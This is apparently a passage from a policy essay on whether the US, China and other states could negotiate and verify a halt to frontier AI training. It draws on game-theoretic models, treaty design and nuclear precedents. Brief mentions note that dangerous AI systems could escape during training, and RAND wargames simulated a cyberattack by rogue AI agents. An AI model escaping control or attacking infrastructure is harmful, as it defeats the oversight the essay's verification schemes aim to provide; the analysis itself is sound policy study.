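*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines what the two countries could verify. The team, which included American and Chinese researchers, turns broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, then discusses three complementary kinds of verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They are cautious about how much of this is usable now, because the mechanisms vary in maturity and finding practical arrangements that both countries would accept will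 take more research, testing and consultation with officials and industry.

Other researchers are somewhat more optimistic about the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware. According to the report, states should be able to verify rules on training in data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort. That would be too late for a halt this winter, but soon enough for one that took several years to negotiate.

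Without special tools, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. One such tool is confidential computing, in which a chip runs agreed software on data that outsiders can't read and produces a record of what it ran. OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have piloted a checking process built on it, and according to an article in Lawfare, developers and regulators could use the approach at scale today. But in the pilot, a company was cooperating with a friendly government. A rival state would own the building, the power supply and the chips, and would have years to look for ways to tamper with them.

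Inspectors could also rerun a sample of a declared training run and check whether the results match. An exact match requires every part of the software to behave identically each time. Engineers have achieved this for running a single model, but doing it for every large training run would mean redesigning much of the software and keeping it fixed.

Companies already report on their models' abilities under rules in the European Union, the United States and China. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such reports don't replace outside checks. Two governments acting quickly could probably count each other's large data centres and monitor their power use, but neither could yet prove to a suspicious rival that all its large clusters were doing only permitted work.

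Governments could start closing this gap before they agree on a halt. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear inspections, recommends building an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority to complete it quickly once leaders want to. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues consider verification a promising subject for joint research between rivals, though they weigh this against the risk of leaking sensitive knowledge. There is some demand from industry too. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

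### When monitoring reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state's security, and sometimes no level of monitoring can do both.

Suppose again that a state that cheats gains 10 if it escapes detection and loses 5 if caught. Inspections also expose secrets, which lowers an honest state's payoff by 6 times the chance that they would detect cheating. A secure halt is worth 3 more to each state than a race.

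| Case | Detection needed | Cost of exposed secrets | Is the halt worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 67% | 4.0 | No |
| Getting caught costs 15 instead of 5 | 40% | 2.4 | Yes |
| Better tools halve the exposure | 67% | 2.0 | Yes |
| The prize for cheating triples | 86% | 5.1 | No |

In the starting case, each state would rather race than accept inspections strict enough to deter cheating. A growing prize makes this problem worse. A heavier penalty helps because lighter inspections can then deter cheating, which is another reason to consider deposits held abroad.

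Verifying a halt could expose valuable secrets. An inspector who watches a training cluster closely might learn how a laboratory gets more out of its chips, and a rival could use that knowledge as soon as the halt ended. The inspector would also learn where the cluster is and how it gets its power, which would help anyone planning sabotage. MIRI lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its draft treaty. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, the Tsinghua scholar Sun expects the sensitivity of nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to make mutual transparency hard to achieve in the near term.

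Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and few other uses, so inspectors can study it without seeing much else. Military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often work identically, so monitoring one means intruding on both a country's military and economic secrets. They call this a "dead zone" for arms control. They would prefer that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from profitable markets.

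A halt avoids part of this problem. If all training above a certain size is forbidden, inspectors don't have to determine whether a run is military or civilian. They still need access to data centres that armies and companies use for other work. The cartel wouldn't stop anyone from training, but its standards could make this access easier by keeping the most sensitive military systems in separate buildings.

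Better tools could reduce the exposure directly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends developing privacy-preserving ways to check hardware. If these worked well enough, inspectors could confirm one narrow claim, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without seeing the model or its training data. This option, the third row of the table, depends on the same immature technology as the rest of verification.

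### Trading secrets on conditions

Even if each government's conduct were verified, both would still have the private information that makes them haggle over terms. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies when rivals can safely exchange such information.

In their main example, Country 1 offers to divide a territory with Country 2, which may be weak or strong. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would discover a vulnerability that Country 1 could attack. Suppose a strong Country 2 would win a war 80% of the time and a weak one 40%, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory's value by fighting. If Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that Country 2 is strong, it does best to offer 0.3 of the territory, which only a weak Country 2 accepts. A strong Country 2 goes to war and expects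 0.7. If it admitted inspectors, Country 1 would offer it no more than 0.7 and then attack the vulnerability. If Country 2 lost 0.3 in that attack, it would end up with 0.4, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights. Both countries would have preferred peace with 0.8 for Country 2 and 0.2 for Country 1.

A laboratory has much the same problem if it can't prove how good its models are without revealing how it trains them.

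Conditional disclosure solves the problem by changing the order of events. Country 2 reveals its strength only if Country 1 has already bound itself to offer 0.8 to a strong opponent and not to exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that when every player can make its actions and disclosures depend on the others' commitments in this way, any feasible outcome can be stable if each player expects at least what it could get if the others united to punish it. This includes every such outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

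The result removes the obstacle that Fey and Ramsay found, because a weak state can no longer get better terms by claiming to be strong. Two strong states would split the stake evenly, a strong state would get 80% of it against a weak one, and any loss from a breakdown, however small, would make a deal possible.

DiGiovanni and Clifton show how computer programs that read each other's code could do this. Each program discloses and cooperates if it finds that the other would too. To keep the two from checking each other forever, each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other completely but report only the agreed decisions, and the box would erase its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else.

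They acknowledge that neither today's human institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough, or able to commit firmly enough, for this to work. A government has no source code that determines how it will act. Inspectors can't forget what they have seen, and leaders who promised to ignore a weak point will decide again once they know where it is.

The theorem also assumes that each player can prove its private information. A secure facility might one day let a country prove that its best model falls below an agreed level without revealing anything else. But there is no comparable test for how much risk a president would accept to avoid halting training.

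## What changes when more than two parties must halt?

A halt by the United States and China would stop most of the world's frontier training, but developers elsewhere could continue. Several companies in each country would also have to stop. Each additional party that can train a frontier model could also break the halt.

### The weakest link

If each of n parties independently halts with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them halt is 0.9ⁿ. The table also uses the version of the race model in which a halted state can't win, a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and the winner takes everything. It assumes that equal parties keep equal chances in a joint halt.

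| Parties | Chance that all halt | Value of a joint halt to each | Cost of losing control (*C*) at which halting beats racing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.20 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.10 | 5.0 |

The last column shows that a joint halt is harder to reach than simple multiplication suggests. As the number of parties grows, each one's share of a joint halt shrinks, but the prize for racing while everyone else has stopped stays the same. A government must therefore fear a catastrophe more, and have more confidence in each rival, before it will halt. With a *C* of 6, it would halt alongside a single rival that it thought 44% likely to stop, but with four rivals it would have to think each about 89% likely to stop.

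Independence is a strong assumption, because governments watch one another and respond to the same events. A frightening accident might persuade all ten parties to halt, and a refusal by Washington might persuade the other nine to carry on. If each party has a 90% chance of halting but they always act alike, the chance that all ten halt is 90%, rather than the 35% implied by independence. The chance could also be zero, if exactly one party always held out and each was equally likely to do so. That extreme is unlikely, but a milder version is plausible, because every party that stops makes racing more attractive to the rest.

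### Waiting for everyone else

The two-player war of attrition also changes when more parties can wait for the others to halt first. Klemperer and Bulow (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, studied contests with any number of contenders and prizes. Their results depend on the losses a contender still bears after it quits.

If contenders stop incurring losses when they quit, as firms do when they leave a crowded industry, all but one of the surplus contenders drop out at once. Of five states competing to halt last, the three with the least to gain would halt immediately, leaving two. But if everyone keeps losing until the contest ends, as when companies lose sales until they settle on a technical standard, when each contender quits doesn't depend on how many others there are or what they do.

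Levin explains the difference with a faculty meeting that can't end until enough professors have volunteered for a committee. If volunteers may leave immediately, anyone who expects to end up on the committee should volunteer early. If volunteers have to stay until the end, volunteering early saves them no time unless it shortens the meeting.

Let *c* be the cost per unit of time after quitting, when holding out costs 1. Let *k* be the number of contenders who still have to quit. With a single prize, the time it takes to get past contenders with value *v* is

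*t*′(*v*) = *c*^(*k* − 1) × *v* · *f*(*v*)/(1 − *F*(*v*)).

This is the two-player rule with an extra factor. When *c* is close to 0, the factor is tiny until only one more contender has to quit, so the early rounds take almost no time. When *c* is 1, the factor is always 1 and everyone quits when the two-player rule says they would.

For prizes worth anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, the formula gives these average lengths for the whole contest.

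| Parties | Quitters pay almost nothing | Everyone pays until the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 1.11 |

The contest takes longer with more parties because the last two are likely to be more resolved. When every party bears losses until the contest ends, ten parties lose an average of 1.11 each, more than the prize could be worth to any of them.

AI is much closer to the second case. A state that halts saves the cost of training and stops adding to the danger, but other states' training can still cause a catastrophe that harms it. If one racer is enough to create the full danger, as Abraham and colleagues assume, halting early gives a state no protection. It may make the state worse off, because the state falls behind while remaining exposed. That would put *c* above 1. With five states, the formula makes the first round 3.4 times as slow when *c*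 is 1.5 as when *c* is 1.

The result is less bleak if one halt prompts others. Levin describes an equilibrium in which five contenders with known values compete for two prizes. All five hold out at first, but as soon as one quits, two more follow. Governments could try to arrange something similar by announcing in advance whose halt they would follow. But the last state would still have to keep its promise after all its rivals had stopped.

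### More racers and better information

More racers can also make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has some ability at building AI and chooses a safety level. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

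The danger depends on how widely teams' abilities vary, because cutting corners seldom changes who wins when they vary a lot. The table uses their formulas for teams that regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Abilities range from 0 to 4 in the middle columns and from 0 to 8 in the last two.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, range 4 | 5 teams, range 4 | 2 teams, range 8 | 5 teams, range 8 |
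|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 8% | 33% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's ability | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

More surprisingly, teams in the table that know everyone's ability are more dangerous than teams that know only their own. They can see when the race is close, so the leader cuts corners to stay ahead. The order can reverse when teams are less hostile and their abilities vary less.

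Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Merging reduces the number of parties that have to keep their word, but everyone else has to trust whoever runs the merged project. It would presumably also increase the concentration of power, one of the dangers identified in a plan reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). That plan would instead have companies in several countries develop AI slowly under a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China.

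In the Armstrong model, the best-placed team always wins, which makes it especially tempting to cut safety in a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the race in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. When races are less decisive, public knowledge of abilities is safer than private knowledge, because a state that sees it is far behind has little reason to take risks with safety. Private knowledge is safer when races are highly decisive, because states that discover they are close sacrifice safety to win.

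The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built up its own missiles. By the time it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Space Race illustrates the opposite danger, that openness can intensify a race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik publicly revealed that the race was close, and the United States gave new priority to a satellite programme it had neglected.

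Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the technology matures. This supports Tan's view that monitoring could calm an AI race early on but set off a sprint near the end. More parties probably make that sprint more likely, because the leaders tend to be closer together. In the Armstrong model, the average gap between the two best teams is a third of the range of abilities with two teams and a sixth with five.

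In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, contribute to the disaster. Each state then bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own choices and invests less in safety. This fits AI if dangerous systems can escape during training, before anyone has won. Their model has only two states, but adding more careless developers would plausibly make the problem worse.

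The racers cannot negotiate a halt in any of these models, which show how bad the race might be without one. Having more racers can give governments a stronger reason to want a halt while making it harder to arrange.

### Starting only when enough states have joined

A treaty can reduce the risk that a state halts alone by taking effect only after certain states have ratified it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. Until a halt treaty reached its threshold, a state that had ratified it could keep training, so ratifying early would put it at little disadvantage.

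The drawback is that any state whose ratification the treaty requires can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty named 44 such states in 1996 and has never entered into force, because several of them have not ratified it.

If ten parties each join independently with probability 0.9, a treaty that needs all ten takes effect only 35% of the time. One that needs at least eight takes effect 93% of the time, but the two missing states might be America and China. If the treaty needs those two and at least six of the other eight, the chance is 78%. That looks like the best compromise, provided the absent states either cannot finish a frontier system or are open to pressure from the members.

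A lower threshold also tempts states to stay out. If eight will halt anyway, a ninth can benefit from the reduced danger, keep training and hire the researchers the others have put out of work. Members therefore need a way to make staying out unattractive.

### Restricting states that stay outside

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China halted too, but the halt was not enforced elsewhere, it would probably gain a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Something similar happened in 1960, when France tested its first nuclear weapon while the existing nuclear powers were observing a pause in testing.

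MIRI, which drafted that agreement, proposes to restrict outsiders mainly through the chip supply. American companies design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and one American and two South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If all these countries and China joined the agreement, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make the best chips, and its existing chips would wear out and become obsolete.

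Members would ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that a company couldn't undercut its rivals by moving abroad. They would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved work, and poorer members would get help with costs. A member could leave, but it would have to help disable its large clusters and other dangerous assets over 12 months. If it then raced for superintelligence, it would face the same sanctions and sabotage as any other state.

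These measures would slow most outsiders, but they depend on suppliers joining early. China is also trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain, so a coalition without it could lose its leverage over time. Members would also have to watch for researchers who move abroad and for governments that secretly sponsor work in a non-member state. MIRI thinks a rogue state with few chips would need many years to make up for the shortage with better methods.

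MIRI accepts that if only cautious states halt, reckless ones can take the lead. How serious this is depends on whether an outsider could finish before the halt ended. Suppose a race among the cautious states carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and an outsider's system would carry a 40% risk. Considering only the danger during the halt, stopping is safer as long as the outsider has less than a 37.5% chance of finishing (0.15/0.40). For two equal members with a *C* of 4 that also care about losing to the outsider, the limit falls to about 32%. An outsider with little chance of finishing therefore isn't a good reason to reject a halt, but a well-equipped one might be.

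*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states use risky technologies before making them safe, gives some reason to think most states outside the coalition would wait. In the model, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The coalition should therefore worry most about outsiders that are both capable and very hostile, which are also the least likely to join.

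Members could reward outsiders as well as punish them. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses by ending it. But when being first is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

*The coalition*, a LessWrong post, presents a halt as a defensive alliance against superintelligence and cites former enemies that united against an urgent common threat. In such an alliance, America and China might find it easier to restrain third countries than each other, much as Washington and Moscow worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But those countries would notice that the two strongest states were keeping their lead.

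### What middle powers could do

Middle powers, which can't compete in the race but have valuable markets, allies or factories, don't have to wait for the two leaders. Under one proposal, they would form a coalition that takes effect once its members account for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, members would only show one another that they were willing. Once the coalition took effect, they would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. They would jointly raise the penalties, up to complete economic isolation, as an outsider's research became more dangerous. In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence.

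The coalition would gain most from recruiting one of the superpowers. A superpower that joined could direct the coalition's pressure at its rival, so each might want to join first. This might work while AI still seems to be one valuable technology among many. Once a superpower thinks superintelligence is close, it may accept enormous economic losses for a chance of total victory.

The coalition could also break up before it got that far. Washington could offer Japan or the Netherlands a separate deal, or threaten each alone, and a member that expected others to give in would have little reason to hold out. Heavy penalties for leaving would help prevent this, but would also make states slower to join.

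Forethought instead advises middle powers to use America's need for their help against China to secure access to frontier AI, to build factories and robots that complement it, and to keep any nuclear deterrent they have. Later, it says, they should make sure that a superintelligence would refuse to crush them. This advice may well be safer for each country acting alone. But as more of them follow it, the American effort gets more help and fewer countries are left to press Washington to stop.

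Chip-making countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could withhold machines or memory from a government that broke a halt. Much of that power already works against China, because the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. Beijing would want some assurance that these countries would also punish an American breach, but that would be hard to give because they depend on the United States for their security.

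### Firms and legislatures

Each government also has to win consent at home. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which governments bargain with each other while each also bargains with the legislators, companies and voters whose support it needs. He called the set of international agreements that would gain enough support at home a government's "win-set". Two governments can conclude a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

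Suppose the American president would accept a halt that left America with at least 55% of the two countries' computing power, and China would let America keep up to 60%. The two governments could settle anywhere in between. If the Senate insisted on 65%, it would reject any treaty the two governments signed. But if it insisted on 58%, the president could truthfully say that 56% wouldn't pass, and get a better deal. Domestic opposition can therefore help a negotiator if it isn't too strong. This gives a president reason to exaggerate it, and Chinese officials know this.

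Putnam distinguished governments that break their word by choice from those that can't deliver what they promised. American treaties need the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so a president could sincerely promise a halt and still fail to get it ratified. He could avoid the vote with an executive agreement, but his successor could cancel it. China's leaders face no comparable vote, so they have fewer formal obstacles to a deal, but they also have less evidence to offer when they say that domestic constraints prevent them from conceding more.

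AI companies would be parties to a halt, but they also lobby against one. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that when a developer finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model, it stops training that model and notifies the other developers. All of them then pause work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. Reporting a danger therefore puts a company at less of a disadvantage, because its rivals also pause.

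Alaga and Schuett describe four ways AI companies could pause. Companies could do so voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or hire a common auditor whose findings would trigger a pause. A law could also require them to test their models and stop. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might violate antitrust law, though using a third party such as the auditor could reduce that risk. Under the voluntary versions, a company could also avoid a pause by not looking for dangers.

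A law would reduce the number of separate promises a halt depends on. If ten companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a voluntary halt, all ten would comply 35% of the time. If the companies were in two countries whose governments were equally reliable and could enforce their laws, the figure would be 81%. That gives companies a strong reason to fight the law. As MIRI points out, firms that bear the costs of compliance will lobby against joining if foreign competitors don't have to comply. The competitors will lobby their own governments to stay out, because they would keep the profits if they succeeded but wouldn't have to pay for a catastrophe.

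## What do past halts and simulated crises show?

States have halted weapons programmes before while their rivals doubted that the halt would last. Four such cases show how well some of the theory's predictions match what governments did, though four are too few to settle the theory and none of the programmes closely resembles frontier AI.

### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. Both kept testing through the summer. In August, experts from East and West agreed in Geneva on a system for monitoring a ban. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. He added in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting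 of Experts Proposing Negotiations* that stopping tests was not in itself disarmament. Talks opened on 31 October without a treaty or inspectors in place.

The 1958 nuclear test moratorium nearly failed in its first week. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September and kept going after the talks began, as Eisenhower complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). His own terms allowed him to test again, but he left the American suspension in place. The Soviet tests stopped, and the moratorium lasted almost three years. A government that punished every breach at once would have ended it. Waiting was probably safe because a few extra tests would hardly change the balance of power.

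Each side could detect the other's large atmospheric explosions from abroad, but underground tests were harder to detect. The Geneva experts had based their estimates largely on a single underground shot, and American shots in October 1958 showed that their system would detect less than they had thought, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* on a discussion in late 1959. Eisenhower proposed banning only atmospheric tests, but the Soviets refused. That December, the physicist Harold Brown reported that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing, according to a summary in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. TIME's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, had already called for new underground tests, arguing that America could not risk falling behind.

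In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared on 29 December that the United States would be "free to resume" testing when the moratorium expired two days later. He promised only to announce any resumption in advance, and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, then conducted about 35 secret experiments, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT would. Whether these counted as tests depended on how a test was defined, and a halt to AI training would raise a similar question about small training runs.

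Eisenhower had replaced a promise not to test with a promise to give notice before testing, yet none of the three countries tested for another 20 months. This counts against the idea that only a binding commitment can restrain rivals. The restraint may have lasted because neither side yet expected to gain much by resuming, and whichever resumed first would be blamed.

France had made no such promise. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. Because France belonged to NATO, Soviet leaders could say that the West was still improving its weapons. But they didn't resume testing until 18 months after the first French test, so an outsider's refusal to stop didn't end the halt immediately. France was also far behind, and an outsider close to the frontier might have been harder to ignore.

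In July 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume that autumn. Soviet diplomats kept negotiating in Geneva while the scientists prepared. Moscow announced the decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. It tested more than 50 others in about two months, including the largest ever, at roughly 50 megatons. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a crisis over Berlin, and the Americans by then had a lead in missiles. The stakes had risen, as in the earlier calculation, where a halt that both sides had been willing to keep ends when the prize grows.

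The United States tested underground two weeks later, but needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests. In March 1962, President John F. Kennedy explained why he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. He said his government had looked into keeping its laboratories permanently ready to test and found it impossible, because the best scientists wouldn't wait for an experiment that might never happen. Powell's point about the cost of deterrence assumes that a state can stay ready if it spends enough, which Kennedy doubted, at least for a democracy. The side planning to resume could choose the date and prepare for it.

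The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, and negotiators returned to the question, but they still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow for suspicious underground tremors. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviets offered two or three. So the treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, but allowed them underground. Eisenhower had made a similar offer in February 1960, to end tests in every environment where controls would work (*The President's News Conference*, 1960). The treaty reduced fallout, but the two countries then conducted more than a thousand underground tests. An AI agreement designed the same way would cover giant training runs in known data centres and leave research largely unrestricted.

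### Iran's two halts

In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In October 2003, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, and a November 2004 agreement extended the suspension to related work such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors could confirm that the machines at declared sites were idle, but not how Iran planned to use the pause. Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later said that during the talks engineers had finished equipping a plant at Isfahan that prepares uranium for enrichment. Iran restarted that plant in August 2005 and resumed enrichment early in 2006.

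A state leading in AI would fear this from a follower that agreed to halt. A new Iranian president took office the week the plant restarted, but the outgoing government had already told inspectors of the decision to restart it, so the change of president doesn't explain that decision.

American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped a secret effort in late 2003 to design a nuclear weapon. Iran denied that the effort had ever existed, so it couldn't cite the halt as evidence of restraint. A government that cancelled a secret training run would have the same difficulty.

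The 2015 nuclear deal was much stricter. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted continuous monitoring in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly found it was keeping to the main limits. In May 2018, Donald Trump withdrew anyway and restored the sanctions. Iran waited a year before it began to exceed the limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the time it needed to produce enough material for a bomb had fallen from about a year to weeks. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

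Good inspections could reveal whether Iran was complying with the nuclear deal, but they couldn't keep the United States in it. Barack Obama had made the deal without the Senate's consent, and his successor, Donald Trump, wanted different things and withdrew. Beijing would be negotiating a halt with Trump too. The withdrawal matches the predictions about changes of leader and executive agreements. It also suggests that verification would do less for a halt than its supporters hope, if open withdrawal is more likely than secret cheating.

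### North Korea and the Soviet Union

North Korea agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors lived near the site and could see that the reactor was off. They couldn't establish how much plutonium North Korea had already extracted, and the agreement put off the inspections that might have settled the question. By the late 1990s, North Korea was also secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, another way to make material for a bomb.

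American officials confronted North Korea about its suspected uranium enrichment in October 2002. The United States and its partners stopped oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Americans had good reason to think that North Korea was cheating, but ending the deal also ended the freeze that had kept the reactor idle for eight years. Both sides had other complaints by then, including long delays in building the promised reactors. In an AI halt, better training methods could present the same problem as uranium enrichment, since inspectors who count chips might miss them.

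The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stockpile. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then built up a huge secret programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

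The United States destroyed its biological weapons stockpile, which looks like a costly signal, but some Soviet officials apparently assumed that it had kept a secret programme, as their own country had. The American government suspected Soviet cheating after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and still didn't resume its own programme. It had nuclear weapons for deterrence and saw little military use for biological ones, so halting was its best choice whatever the Soviet Union did. Few American or Chinese officials would say that halting frontier AI training is their best choice whatever the other country does.

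### What threats have achieved

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied in full in 87 episodes (41.4%). The table compares success rates by type of challenger, the state that makes the threat.

| Feature of the threat | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
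|---|---|---|
| Challenger mobilises troops or shows force | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Challenger spends more on its military | 36.2% | 59.6% |
| Challenger is a democracy | 40.0% | 42.1% |

The first row fits the theory of costly signals. The last row doesn't support Fearon's prediction that democracies' higher audience costs make their threats more believable. Sechser suggests that powerful challengers do badly because a target that gives in to one has more reason to expect further demands. If so, a strong state has to work harder to convince targets that it won't demand more. These comparisons don't control for other differences between the cases.

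Sechser's rules also exclude much of what governments might do about AI. A demand to stop training already under way would count if force backed it, but a warning not to start a run or a threat to cut off chips would not. Major powers threatened each other in only 20 of the 242 pairings of challenger and target, so the data offer little evidence about the United States and China.

Selection is a further difficulty, because states choose which disputes become crises. Suppose a strong state wants something from 100 others. Seventy give way at a hint, without an explicit threat. It threatens the other 30, and ten comply. A weak state that wants the same thing gets it from 20 states by hinting. It then threatens only the 20 others it thinks most likely to yield, and 12 do. A dataset of explicit threats would show success rates of 33% for the strong state and 60% for the weak one, although the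 strong state got what it wanted from 80 states and the weak one from 32.

In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons. A nuclear advantage should affect a crisis's outcome only if the states hadn't accounted for it before the dispute began. They find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30% of the time. *Standoffs* examines more than 200 threats and finds that nuclear states do no better than others, even against weaker opponents. It concludes that nuclear threats are mostly not believed because they would be too damaging to carry out. Selection into disputes could also produce some of this pattern.

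Successful deterrence is even harder to count because, as Lebow and Stein (1990) stressed, a state that never acts may never have meant to. More detailed records don't necessarily support the theory. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* uses more than 124,000 archival documents to list every compellent threat and mobilisation by American presidents since 1970, and its results cast doubt on both tied hands and sunk costs.

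The record of past halts has its own selection problem. Proposals that governments never dared to make leave little trace, and a state that cheated without being caught looks the same as one that complied. Nobody can estimate from these four cases how often halts succeed.

### AI wargames

No government has negotiated a halt to frontier training, so researchers have had people role-play one. In *Intelligence Rising*, typically four teams play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). In a 12-player session in Paris, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan (TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*). The session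 isn't evidence for that link, because it was a judgement by the people running the game. Facilitators who reviewed 43 games reported that international agreements repeatedly emerged but were hard to sustain.

In RAND's exercises, participants play American officials. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government help.

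The participants had all read the same briefing. Those who worried more about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or hindering China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. In the Roussel model's terms, they differed over *W*, the value of winning, and *C*, the cost of losing control. This supports the model's assumption that a government's choice depends on those values. It also suggests that a rival would have to guess which officials the president was listening to.

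RAND also ran four simulations of a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. None of these would persuade another country to stop training.

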